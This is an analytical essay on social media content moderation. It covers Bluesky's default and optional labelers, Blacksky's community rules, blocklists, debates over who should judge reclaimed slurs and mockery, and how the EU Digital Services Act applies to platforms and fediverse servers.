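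Optional labelers cover more than toxicity. In *content moderation*, White mentions some that mark AI-generated images, spoilers, common phobias and posts about beans. By April 2025, 307 labelers were active, and the optional ones had issued 34.5 million labels, compared with 12.3 million from the company.

### What the default service labels

Labelers publish their decisions, so outsiders can study Bluesky's moderation in a way they rarely can on other large platforms. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 10.68 million labels that the default service applied to posts in 2025. They could not retrieve the posts behind another five million labels, in some cases because the posts no longer existed.

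The table shows the median time between a post and its label, the share of labelled posts in English, and how often the researchers agreed that a labelled post was harmful.

| Label | Median delay | In English | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 69% | 100% |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 65% | 86% |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 64% | 80% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 93% | 89% |
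| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 90% | 67% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 97% | 51% |

The paper's introduction gives 7.1 seconds for "porn" instead of 5.5, but either figure implies that software applies the label. Bluesky's transparency report for 2025 (Bluesky, 2026) confirms that software applies about 95% of all labels, while people apply every "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" label.

The 8.4 days were mostly waiting time, so they don't show that rudeness is hard to judge. Bluesky began 2025 with a large backlog after many people joined around the American election. The delay still limits what the label can achieve, since many readers will have seen a reply long before it is labelled.

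Of the posts labelled "rude", 97% were in English, and fewer than 8,000 were in any other language. That English share is very high compared with the software's labels, where about two thirds of the posts are in English. The comparison is rough, but the software judges images, which look the same whatever language the caption is in. Speakers of other languages may report fewer posts, the moderators may read mainly English, or English threads may be ruder. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

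Bluesky also runs separate labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national law, not to reflect each country's idea of rudeness. Each applies automatically to anyone who connects from that country, and users can't switch it off. Germany's had issued 68 labels, Turkey's 31 and Brazil's 16, nearly all to hide particular posts or accounts. India's and Russia's had issued none.

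### How accurate are the labels?

In Singh and colleagues' study, two of the researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones against Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. Precision, the share of labelled posts that were harmful, was 0.837. Recall, the share of harmful posts that had a label, was 0.222.

The precision figure gives equal weight to nine labels, although "porn" is more than 30 times as common as "rude". If each label were weighted by how often it is used, precision would be about 0.95. Neither figure measures how well the service handles disrespect. The researchers considered only 57 of the 112 posts labelled "rude" harmful. They counted a post as correctly labelled even if they found it harmful for another reason, so they may have considered even fewer of these posts rude.

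Missing context probably explains some of this disagreement. Nearly all the "rude" posts in the sample were replies, and the researchers read each one without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen. Most of the "threat" posts were replies too, but the researchers agreed with the label on 91% of them. A death threat is often recognisable without context, whereas "nice work, idiot" could be an insult or a joke between friends.

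The recall figure is much less certain because it rests on 27 harmful posts, six of which Bluesky had labelled. With so few posts, the true recall could be between about 11% and 41%. Ten of the posts were in categories that software handles, and the software labelled six of them. The other 17 needed a human moderator, and none had a label.

A rough calculation supports that last result. If 17 in every 1,000 posts needed a label that people apply by hand, about 24 million of the 1.41 billion posts made in 2025 would have needed one. Bluesky applied about 524,000 of these labels, or about 2% of the number needed. Moderators mostly see what users report, and only about 3% of users reported anything that year. Whether a rude reply gets a label therefore depends heavily on whether someone who files reports saw it.

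The amount of enforcement can also change much faster than the user base. People at Bluesky applied 22,412 "rude" labels in 2024, according to its moderation report for that year, and about 295,000 in 2025, while the number of users grew by only about 60%.

### Could software judge rudeness?

A company called Hive scores each image on Bluesky for 128 visual features, and Bluesky's published code uses fixed thresholds to turn 16 of those scores into labels. For example, an image with a self-harm score of 0.96 or more gets the "self-harm" label. This kind of automation works well for pornography because an explicit image is usually explicit whoever posts it.

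Layered moderation works less well when a post's meaning depends on its purpose. Singh and colleagues found a cluster of posts labelled "self-harm" that showed an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. People had shared it to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery, but the software had apparently recognised only the scars.

Rudeness depends on context more often. The existing "rude" labels would also be poor training data for a classifier, because they are almost all in English, they mainly cover posts that someone reported, and the researchers disagreed with about half of them.

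The audit didn't test any software on rude text, so it can't show that software would do worse than Bluesky's moderators. It also can't show that groups disagree about rudeness, because it compared one company's moderators with three researchers and didn't report anyone's background. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested seven language models, three of them small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, on Bluesky's criteria for "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". It treated the labels of Bluesky's moderators and two of the paper's authors as correct, so its scores measure agreement with those few people.

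Bluesky has already automated a similar judgement without using labels. In October 2025, it began testing software that detects toxic, off-topic or bad-faith replies and moves them behind an extra click unless the reader follows the author. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%, but that doesn't show how accurately the software judges replies. People can't report replies they never see, whether or not the software was right to hide them, and Bluesky also changed its reporting categories late that year.

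Human moderators at Bluesky have limited context too. In *Moderating With Humans, For Humans*, a post written from the company's perspective, aaron explains that Bluesky doesn't collect or try to infer users' gender, religion or politics. This protects privacy, but it makes reclaimed slurs hard to judge. If someone replies "kill yourself", moderators judge the words without considering whether the recipient knows it's a joke.

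### Blacksky's rules

Blacksky is a community for Black users that Rudy Fraser launched in 2023 as a feed on Bluesky. It now has its own app, servers and moderators. Only Black people may post in its main feed. Blacksky developed its guidelines with input from 645 members. It gives priority to Black moderators and considers intent and cultural context in its decisions (Blacksky, 2025).

Blacksky's labeler has labels for harms that the default service has no specific label for, such as anti-Black harassment and misogynoir, which is racism and sexism directed at Black women and gender-variant people. In September 2026, *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) announced a label for digital blackface, such as non-Black people posing as Black online. Members vote on new labels. Another optional labeler, Shadowbanner (2025), recommends that its subscribers add Blacksky's labeler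 because it specialises in anti-Black racism.

Blacksky treats a racial slur aimed at a person or group as an automatic violation, even if some letters are replaced. Its rules list a Black user reclaiming a slur among friends as a non-harassing context, and they protect people who quote a slur to condemn it. Under these rules, moderators generally don't label or remove provocative language, such as lyrics, that isn't directed as harassment.

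Blacksky's rules are more lenient than Bluesky's in some ways but stricter in others. Blacksky also labels generalisations based on internalised anti-Blackness, such as "respectability politics". Black people disagree about such arguments, just as they disagree about reclaimed slurs, so having Black moderators doesn't settle every case. The 645 people who helped write the guidelines are also a small part of the community, equal to about one in 500 of the 350,000 monthly visitors that Bloomberg reported in an article Blacksky quotes.

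Fraser told the New Yorker that Blacksky's team can get an automatic alert when someone uses a slur in a post, username or profile. With these alerts, the team doesn't have to rely on user reports to find slurs, and a person still decides whether the slur was abusive. The alerts cannot detect hostility that contains no slur.

### When the two standards conflict

An optional labeler can add a label, but it can't remove one that Bluesky has applied. Suppose a Black user jokes with a friend using a reclaimed slur, and a Bluesky moderator labels the post "rude", though Blacksky would not. Suppose also that Blacksky labels a post that stereotypes Black people, but Bluesky does not. The table shows what three readers of the Bluesky app would see.

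| Reader | The joke | A stranger's insult labelled "rude" | The stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the default settings | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| Adds Blacksky's labeler and hides what it labels | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Also ignores "rude" | Shown | Shown | Hidden |

Subscribing to Blacksky makes moderation stricter about the stereotype, but a reader who wants to see the joke still has to ignore every "rude" label, including those on real insults. The app has no setting for following Blacksky's decisions on slurs and Bluesky's on everything else. Layering therefore works better for communities that want more protection than for those that think default moderation wrongly labels what they say.

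Even Blacksky's feed relies partly on the default service. According to Blacksky's documentation, the feed filters out anything that Bluesky's AI-based labeler has labelled, although a later passage mentions only sexually explicit images. If the broader rule applies, a Black user's post of the 1863 photograph could disappear from a Black community's feed because Bluesky's software mislabelled it.

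### Machine learning or peer moderators?

In early 2026, Blacksky planned posts that only its members could see. Bluesky's moderators would have no access to them, so Blacksky would have to do all the moderation itself. In a proposal to members, marisa, in *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, set out three options:

- **Machine learning:** software would check images and videos, with human review and appeals. Blacksky would first test open models on about 100,000 recent uploads and adjust the threshold.
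- **Peer moderators:** ten to fifteen trained members would report posts, and the reason they chose would immediately become a label. Staff would check a random sample each week.
- **Both:** members and software would share the work.

The main arguments for software were the number of uploads and the harm to people who view disturbing material all day. If peer moderators had to look at all 100,000 monthly uploads, each would see between 220 and 330 a day. The argument for peer moderation was that it gives the community the most control.

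Blacksky did automate enforcement when it launched the posts, according to *Who Moderates?* (2026), MIT Media Lab's announcement of a September talk by a Blacksky engineer. The announcement describes the system as faithful to the community's guidelines but doesn't include the result of the vote or any accuracy figures.

The proposal promised quarterly reports on how many of the software's labels human moderators later removed. Those reports would show how often the software flags harmless posts, but not how often it misses harmful ones. If the software labelled 1,000 images and moderators removed 50 of those labels, it would look 95% accurate even if it had missed another 1,000 harmful images.

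The proposal applied machine learning only to images and video, so it would not have been used to judge whether a written slur was friendly. Automating that judgment would require examples labelled by people who know the community.

### Community blocklists

Blocklists are a simpler way to share moderation. Anyone can publish a list of accounts, and everyone who subscribes to it blocks all of them, including accounts the creator adds later. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) studied all 39,589 blocklists on Bluesky in April 2025, when the network had 34 million users.

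More than half of the lists had no subscribers. The others contained 8.8% of all users. Only 2.5% of users subscribed to a list, but their subscriptions created 16 billion blocks, over 100 times as many as people made individually. The listed accounts had written two thirds of all posts on Bluesky, so each of those posts was hidden from at least one subscriber, though not necessarily from most readers.

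A few people hold much of the control. The 100 most popular lists, created by just 79 people, had 66% of subscribers. A mistake by one of those people can cut an account off from hundreds of thousands of readers, and users have complained of being listed in error. Almost a third of listed accounts had never posted, including some on lists meant to stop spam. Some may be dormant spam accounts, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate.

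Six of the 15 most popular lists filter by politics or ideology rather than manners, with names such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts". Among people with at least ten posts, about 40% of both left-leaning and right-leaning users were on a blocklist, compared with 27% of neutral users. Listed users also had higher toxicity scores from the classifier Detoxify. Each user's score came from their single most toxic post, which tends to give lower scores to people who post rarely, but the gap remained when the researchers compared users of similar visibility.

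Sokoto and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn each list's criteria. They trained one general model to predict whom individual users block, and a separate model for each of 858 lists. More than 90% of the separate models did better than the general one. Half had an AUC above 0.95, meaning they would rank a random listed user above a random unlisted one more than 95% of the time. The general model, with an AUC of 0.80, relied mostly on how popular and active a user was, while the list models relied more on topics and toxicity.

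The researchers conclude that a single moderation model for everyone would be inappropriate. The result suggests that lists follow distinct rules, but the test was easier than real moderation. Many Bluesky accounts hardly post, so a model could identify members of a political list just because they write about politics, without having to distinguish abusive accounts from civil ones. The general model also had a harder task, because a block by just one annoyed user counted as a positive example.

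A blocklist is also less selective than a label. It hides everything an account posts, just as a Mastodon instance can block a whole server. By contrast, 97% of the labels Bluesky applied in 2025 were on individual pieces of content.

### The reach of an optional layer

Blacksky's labeler cannot delete anything from the network. If it labels a post as anti-Black harassment, subscribers can hide the post, but everyone else can still read, share and add to it. That may spare the target from seeing the abuse without stopping other people from joining in.

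Subscriptions to labelers are private, so nobody outside the services involved can count how many people are protected in this way. Blocklist subscriptions are public, and 2.5% of accounts use them. This suggests that most people never add optional moderation, though many of the other accounts are inactive. For people who keep the default settings, Bluesky applies only its own definition of "rude".

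Optional labelers don't necessarily give ordinary members a say either. *PMsky, enabling Peer Moderation on Bluesky*, from atprotocol.dev, objects that labelers too are small groups deciding in private, and proposes that users vote on labels. A minority within the community could still be outvoted.

A community that wants to replace the default standard rather than add to it has to run its own app. Blacksky's app has its labeler built in, so users don't need to subscribe, and Bluesky's moderators cannot see its members-only posts. But Blacksky has to pay for the servers, find the moderators and deal with the images that Bluesky's software would otherwise check. Few communities have the money or the volunteers to do the same.

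## Whose judgement should decide, and what should stay common to all?

A common rule is the best basis for removing a post for everyone, provided that authors can appeal and the affected groups help write its exceptions. Communities and individual readers are better placed to decide what else to keep out of their own feeds.

### Five answers, two posts

In 2025, an Instagram user filmed a walk through Berlin and joked in Turkish about shocking the city's Turks, using a Turkish slur for gay men as a self-description. Meta removed the video for hateful conduct. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, discusses the case in its decision *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). It can be compared with the earlier example of a post mocking the way immigrants speak.

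Each of five possible judges has a good argument in its favour:

- **The majority:** everyone's view counts equally, and no group has to prove that it deserves extra weight.
- **The target group:** its members bear the harm, and they are more likely to recognise a disguised insult or a friendly use of a slur.
- **The community where the post appears:** its members know the jokes and often the author, and people who dislike its norms can leave.
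- **The individual reader:** readers know what upsets them, and hiding a post from one person takes nothing away from anyone else.
- **A common rule for everyone:** authors can find out in advance what is forbidden, and can appeal if a moderator gets it wrong.

Suppose that most people read the slur as an insult, but most LGBTQ people accept it from another LGBTQ person. Suppose also that most immigrants object to the mockery and most other people don't.

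| Who decides | The Berlin video | The post mocking immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Removed | Stays up |
| Target group | Stays up | Removed |
| Community | Stays up on a queer server, perhaps not elsewhere | Removed on a server for immigrants, stays up on a forum that enjoys such jokes |
| Individual reader | Hidden from readers who filter out the slur | Hidden from readers who filter out such mockery |
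| Common rule | Stays up if the rule lets people use slurs about themselves | Removed if the rule treats mocking an accent as an attack |

The majority and the target group disagree about both posts, and neither is always the stricter of the two.

### When the majority decides

Under majority rule, the same minority can lose every time. Chen and Lee (2026) tested this in *Whose Judgments Count?*, using Kumar and colleagues' data on which comments people wanted removed. They drew simulated teams of 20 moderators from the participants. If anyone on a team had rated a comment, the answer of one such member decided whether it stayed up. They then measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity that each group perceived in the remaining comments.

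Perceived toxicity fell by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men when the pool of moderators matched the US population, and by 12.1% and 15.0% when it resembled Reddit's mostly male moderators. Black users benefited least of the four racial groups in all four pools modelled on real populations, with reductions of 10.6% to 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did not benefit as much as others until they made up about 40% of the pool. When a majority of five moderators decided each comment, that threshold rose to about 70%, and Black users had to make up about 60% of the pool to benefit as much as White users.

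Some of this pattern may come from having only about five raters per comment, which meant that the "Black rating" was often one person's. If that person was also the simulated moderator, the decision would match the group's view only because both came from the same individual. Perceived toxicity fell by 26.6% for Hispanic users with the representative pool, so being in a minority doesn't explain everything. The measure also ignores acceptable posts that a team removes. A team that left up only the mildest comments would score well with every group, even if it had deleted many videos like the one from Berlin.

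Finding a comment toxic is also different from wanting it removed. Chen and Lee estimate that, among people who judged the same comments, women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30%, although women perceived no more toxicity than men did. So even when most people call a post toxic, most may not want it deleted.

Defenders of voting could lower the threshold so that one objection out of five removes a post. Chen and Lee report a similar pattern of group differences under that rule. The rule would also remove more posts that use reclaimed slurs, because one person who misread the slur could get the post deleted.

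### When the target group decides

Suvarna and colleagues argue that ingroup labels should be the gold standard for detecting toxicity. But members of a group often disagree, as Chance and colleagues found for reclaimed slurs. A platform that defers to "the queer view" can therefore end up following only the queer people it happened to ask.

Knowing who wrote a post may settle many cases. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators considered 15.5% of posts containing slurs against queer people harmful if the author belonged to the group, and 82.4% harmful if the author did not. These percentages exclude posts on which annotators took opposite extremes, so they make the issue look clearer than it is. Chance and colleagues' annotators also judged posts under both assumptions, and they still barely agreed on what to report (an alpha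 of 0.18 for authors in the group and 0.15 for outsiders).

Supporters of deferring to the target group can accept that its members disagree. A platform could follow the majority within the group, or leave a post up with a warning when the group is split. Disagreement among gay people about a slur for gay men doesn't show that straight people would judge it better.

It can also be unclear which group to ask. Another post in the Oversight Board's decision shows a rap battle in which a White rapper repeats a Black opponent's lines, replacing the n-word with "cracker", a slur for White people. A literal rule of deferring to the group a slur targets would leave the decision to White people in general, although rap fans would probably understand the exchange better.

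### When the community decides

Moderators of a queer server would probably understand the Berlin joke, and Blacksky's rules similarly allow Black users to reclaim slurs among friends. The mocking post is a harder case because, if it appears on a forum whose members enjoy ridiculing immigrants, deferring to the community protects the ridicule.

An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) argued that platforms have to take a stand, and asked whether they should listen to users who think child sexual abuse material is acceptable. Few people would say they should, but that material is illegal almost everywhere, so the example doesn't show how platforms should treat mockery that the law allows.

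Defenders of community control can reply that other communities are free to cut the forum off, as many Mastodon instances did with Gab. That protects people elsewhere, but not an immigrant who joined the forum to talk about football and must now put up with the jokes or leave.

In *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025) extend community control to training data. Because annotators' values influence any dataset, they propose that developers and communities choose this bias deliberately, by using annotators who reflect the community's members. Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* that the usual alternative to labelling new data is to reuse a ready-made model. A community that reuses a model takes on the bias of annotators it did not choose.

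The first team analysed which characteristics influenced how 2,180 Americans judged whether 101 comments were harmful. Religion and political party had the greatest influence, followed by political ideology, then identities such as age, gender, race and sexual orientation. Party and ideology overlap a great deal, so it is hard to tell which matters more. The low rank of identity fits the earlier evidence that beliefs predict ratings better than demographic traits do.

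A queer server could use this method to train a classifier that doesn't flag the Berlin video, and the hostile forum could use it to train one that doesn't flag the mockery. Choosing a bias openly makes it easier to criticise, but not necessarily easier to defend. The proposal also suits a community whose members share similar values better than a general platform, where any choice of annotators would favour some users over others.

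### When each reader decides

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues that a shared boundary will always leave up some posts that certain people find harmful and remove others that many people find harmless. It proposes software that changes a post for a reader who would find it harmful, instead of removing it for everyone.

This would work well for the Berlin video. A gay man who grew up hearing the slur as an insult could avoid the video without taking it away from the author's friends. A filter would help much less with the post mocking immigrants because, as with Blacksky's labels, people who haven't hidden the post can still read it and join in. If the post included someone's home address, a filter could hide it from that person and leave them unaware of the danger.

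Supporters of personal filters can answer that these harms need different tools. Filters can spare people distressing material, while moderators remove threats, harassment and private information. That division is sensible, but someone other than the reader still has to decide what counts as harassment.

### When one rule applies to everyone

Meta's rule on slurs forbids using them against people but allows them "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the intent is clear, so it permitted the Berlin video all along. Meta restored the video and four other posts after the Oversight Board took up the users' appeals. Only one of the five was in English. Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) acknowledges that the company had made the same mistake with a drag performer's caption.

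An appeal can correct such mistakes, but an exception in the rules is of little use until a moderator or a model recognises when it applies. The cases can't show how often Meta gets this wrong, because the Board selected them from appeals in which Meta then admitted an error.

Someone also has to decide what the rule forbids. Meta revised its hateful conduct policy in January 2025. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* reports that the Oversight Board later agreed that Meta could leave up two videos about trans women, one of which showed a woman confronting a trans woman in a bathroom. The policy applied to everyone before and after the revision, and Meta decided its content both times.

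Even a rule that ignores people's views can affect groups differently. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a platform with a majority and a minority group. Under neutral moderation, majority readers see more posts they agree with and minority readers see fewer. Majority authors benefit from this change, while minority authors face more hostility. Nobody has shown that real platforms behave like the model, but the result supports the paper's advice to check moderation for fairness between groups as well as for accuracy.

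Supporters of a common rule may reply that outsiders can challenge and improve its norms. In its "Reclaiming Arabic Words" decision, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta regularly consult minorities in each country about the slurs used against them. The Board has also asked Meta to publish audits that compare accuracy across languages, but Meta had not released those figures by June 2026. In May 2026, 73 of the Board's recommendations were still in progress.

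### Which posts should a rule treat alike?

A common rule should treat similar posts alike, but people disagree about which posts are similar. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 annotators pairs of comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. Annotators could answer that deleting only one comment would be unfair, or choose one of three answers that accepted unequal treatment. They also guessed what the average American would say. Each annotator judged 20 of 1,500 pairs, which the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

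The table shows each group's odds of accepting unequal treatment, divided by the comparison group's odds.

| Annotators | Compared with | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.97 (not significant) |
| White | Non-White | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
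| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school only | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |

If 30% of people under 38 accepted unequal treatment, about 27% of older people would. The paper's discussion of age reverses the direction shown in its figures. Race and LGBTQ+ identity had significant effects only on what people thought the average American would say. The regression again had no term for individual annotators, so even the significant differences are uncertain.

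Lerner and colleagues then compared two systems for combining the answers. Both predicted people's guesses about the average American's views, because the researchers had too few answers about personal views. One system was a single classifier that learned from every answer equally, which gave larger groups more influence. The other trained a separate classifier for each of nine groups, such as women, White people and Republicans, and gave each classifier one vote. In jury learning, by contrast, the operator decides how many seats each group gets.

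The next table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50.

| Whose answers | Every answer equal | One vote per group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White annotators | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| White annotators | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Annotators under 38 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| Non-White Republican women aged 38 or over (5 people) | 44.7 | 54.8 |
| Non-White Democratic men aged 38 or over (377 people) | 56.5 | 59.8 |

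Giving each group one vote produced significantly better predictions for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse predictions for none. The equal votes may not be the reason, because several models combined usually predict better than one, and the study did not test nine classifiers trained on random sets of annotators. Predictions also improved for the largest combination, with 377 people, although equal votes should have reduced its influence. The gap in accuracy between White and non-White annotators grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points.

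A classifier trained on a group's own labels wasn't always the best at predicting that group's answers. The classifier trained on non-White annotators scored 55.6 on non-White annotators' answers, while the one trained on White annotators scored 58.4 on the same answers. There were more White annotators, so their classifier probably had more data to learn from. A group can therefore be poorly represented even by its own classifier if few of its members supplied labels.

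### Asking annotators who they are

A platform can give groups a say only if it knows which annotators belong to them. Lerner and colleagues recorded six traits for each annotator and published the data after removing identifying information, but some annotators may still be identifiable. Only five were non-White Republican women aged 38 or over, a group defined by four traits. Adding education and LGBTQ+ identity could single one of them out, and someone who knew she had taken part might then be able to find her answers.

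Anonymity is even harder to protect on small servers. If a server has two immigrant labellers and publishes the average of their ratings, each can work out how the other rated the posts.

European data protection law restricts the use of information about race, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A community that wanted to choose its bias precisely might need some of this information, because religion and party were the strongest influences in the study by Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues. It could instead ask volunteers to label a few contested posts and select annotators by their answers. This would reveal less about the volunteers, but outsiders could not check whether a particular group was represented.

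Authors face a similar problem when they defend a reclaimed slur. In the appeal over the Berlin video, its author said they belonged to the group the slur targets. Meta now lets people add such context to an appeal, but not everyone can safely tell a company that they are gay.

### The legal minimum in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, doesn't define toxicity or rudeness. Platforms can still decide what to forbid beyond illegal content, but the law regulates how they explain and review their decisions. A platform that removes, hides or demotes a post must normally tell the author why, whether software was involved and how to challenge the decision. This applies to posts that break the platform's own rules as well as to illegal ones.

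Many of the duties depend on the size of the enterprise. Small enterprises have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

| Duty | Micro and small enterprises | Larger platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Publish clear rules, including how software enforces them | Yes | Yes |
| Provide a way to report illegal content | Yes | Yes |
| Give reasons for restricting a post | Yes | Yes |
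| Publish a yearly moderation report, with error rates for software | No | Yes |
| Offer a free internal appeal for at least six months | No | Yes |
| Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | No | Yes |

Qualified staff must supervise the internal appeals, so software alone cannot decide them. The decisions of the outside bodies that settle disputes do not bind either side.

These duties can apply to a Mastodon server run by one volunteer. IFTAS's *DSA Guide for the Fediverse* (2024) warns that the law probably affects any server that has members in the EU or is publicly visible there, wherever its owner lives. The DSA covers services "normally provided for remuneration", so it may not cover servers that volunteers run for free. But *Unpacking the Fediverse* (Gürtler, 2025) and *Taming the “Free”*, a guide for administrators by van Rijnswou and Verboom, both treat each server as a platform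 under the law. *Taming the “Free”* adds that regulators are less likely to focus on small services, and advises administrators above all to be open about how they moderate.

Even the reduced duties are a burden for volunteers. AlgorithmWatch's *The fediverse is growing, but power imbalances might stay* points out that administrators would have to read 102 pages of law to learn their obligations, and says lawmakers did not have non-commercial networks in mind when they wrote it.

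The exemption creates a different problem for users, because a small organisation can run a large server. Mastodon.social had about 2.3 million registered accounts in January 2025, and Gürtler notes that the company behind it counted as a small enterprise. Under the DSA, the server's users therefore had a right to an explanation when moderators removed a post, but not to an internal appeal. A server can offer appeals voluntarily, but that takes time from the few moderators who handle its reports.

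Federation complicates both rights. The duty to explain applies only when a server knows how to contact the person affected. If server X deletes its copy of a post from server Z, it may have no contact details for the author, who may never learn that X's users can't see the post. Even if the author finds out and persuades X to restore the post, other servers that deleted their copies don't have to restore theirs.
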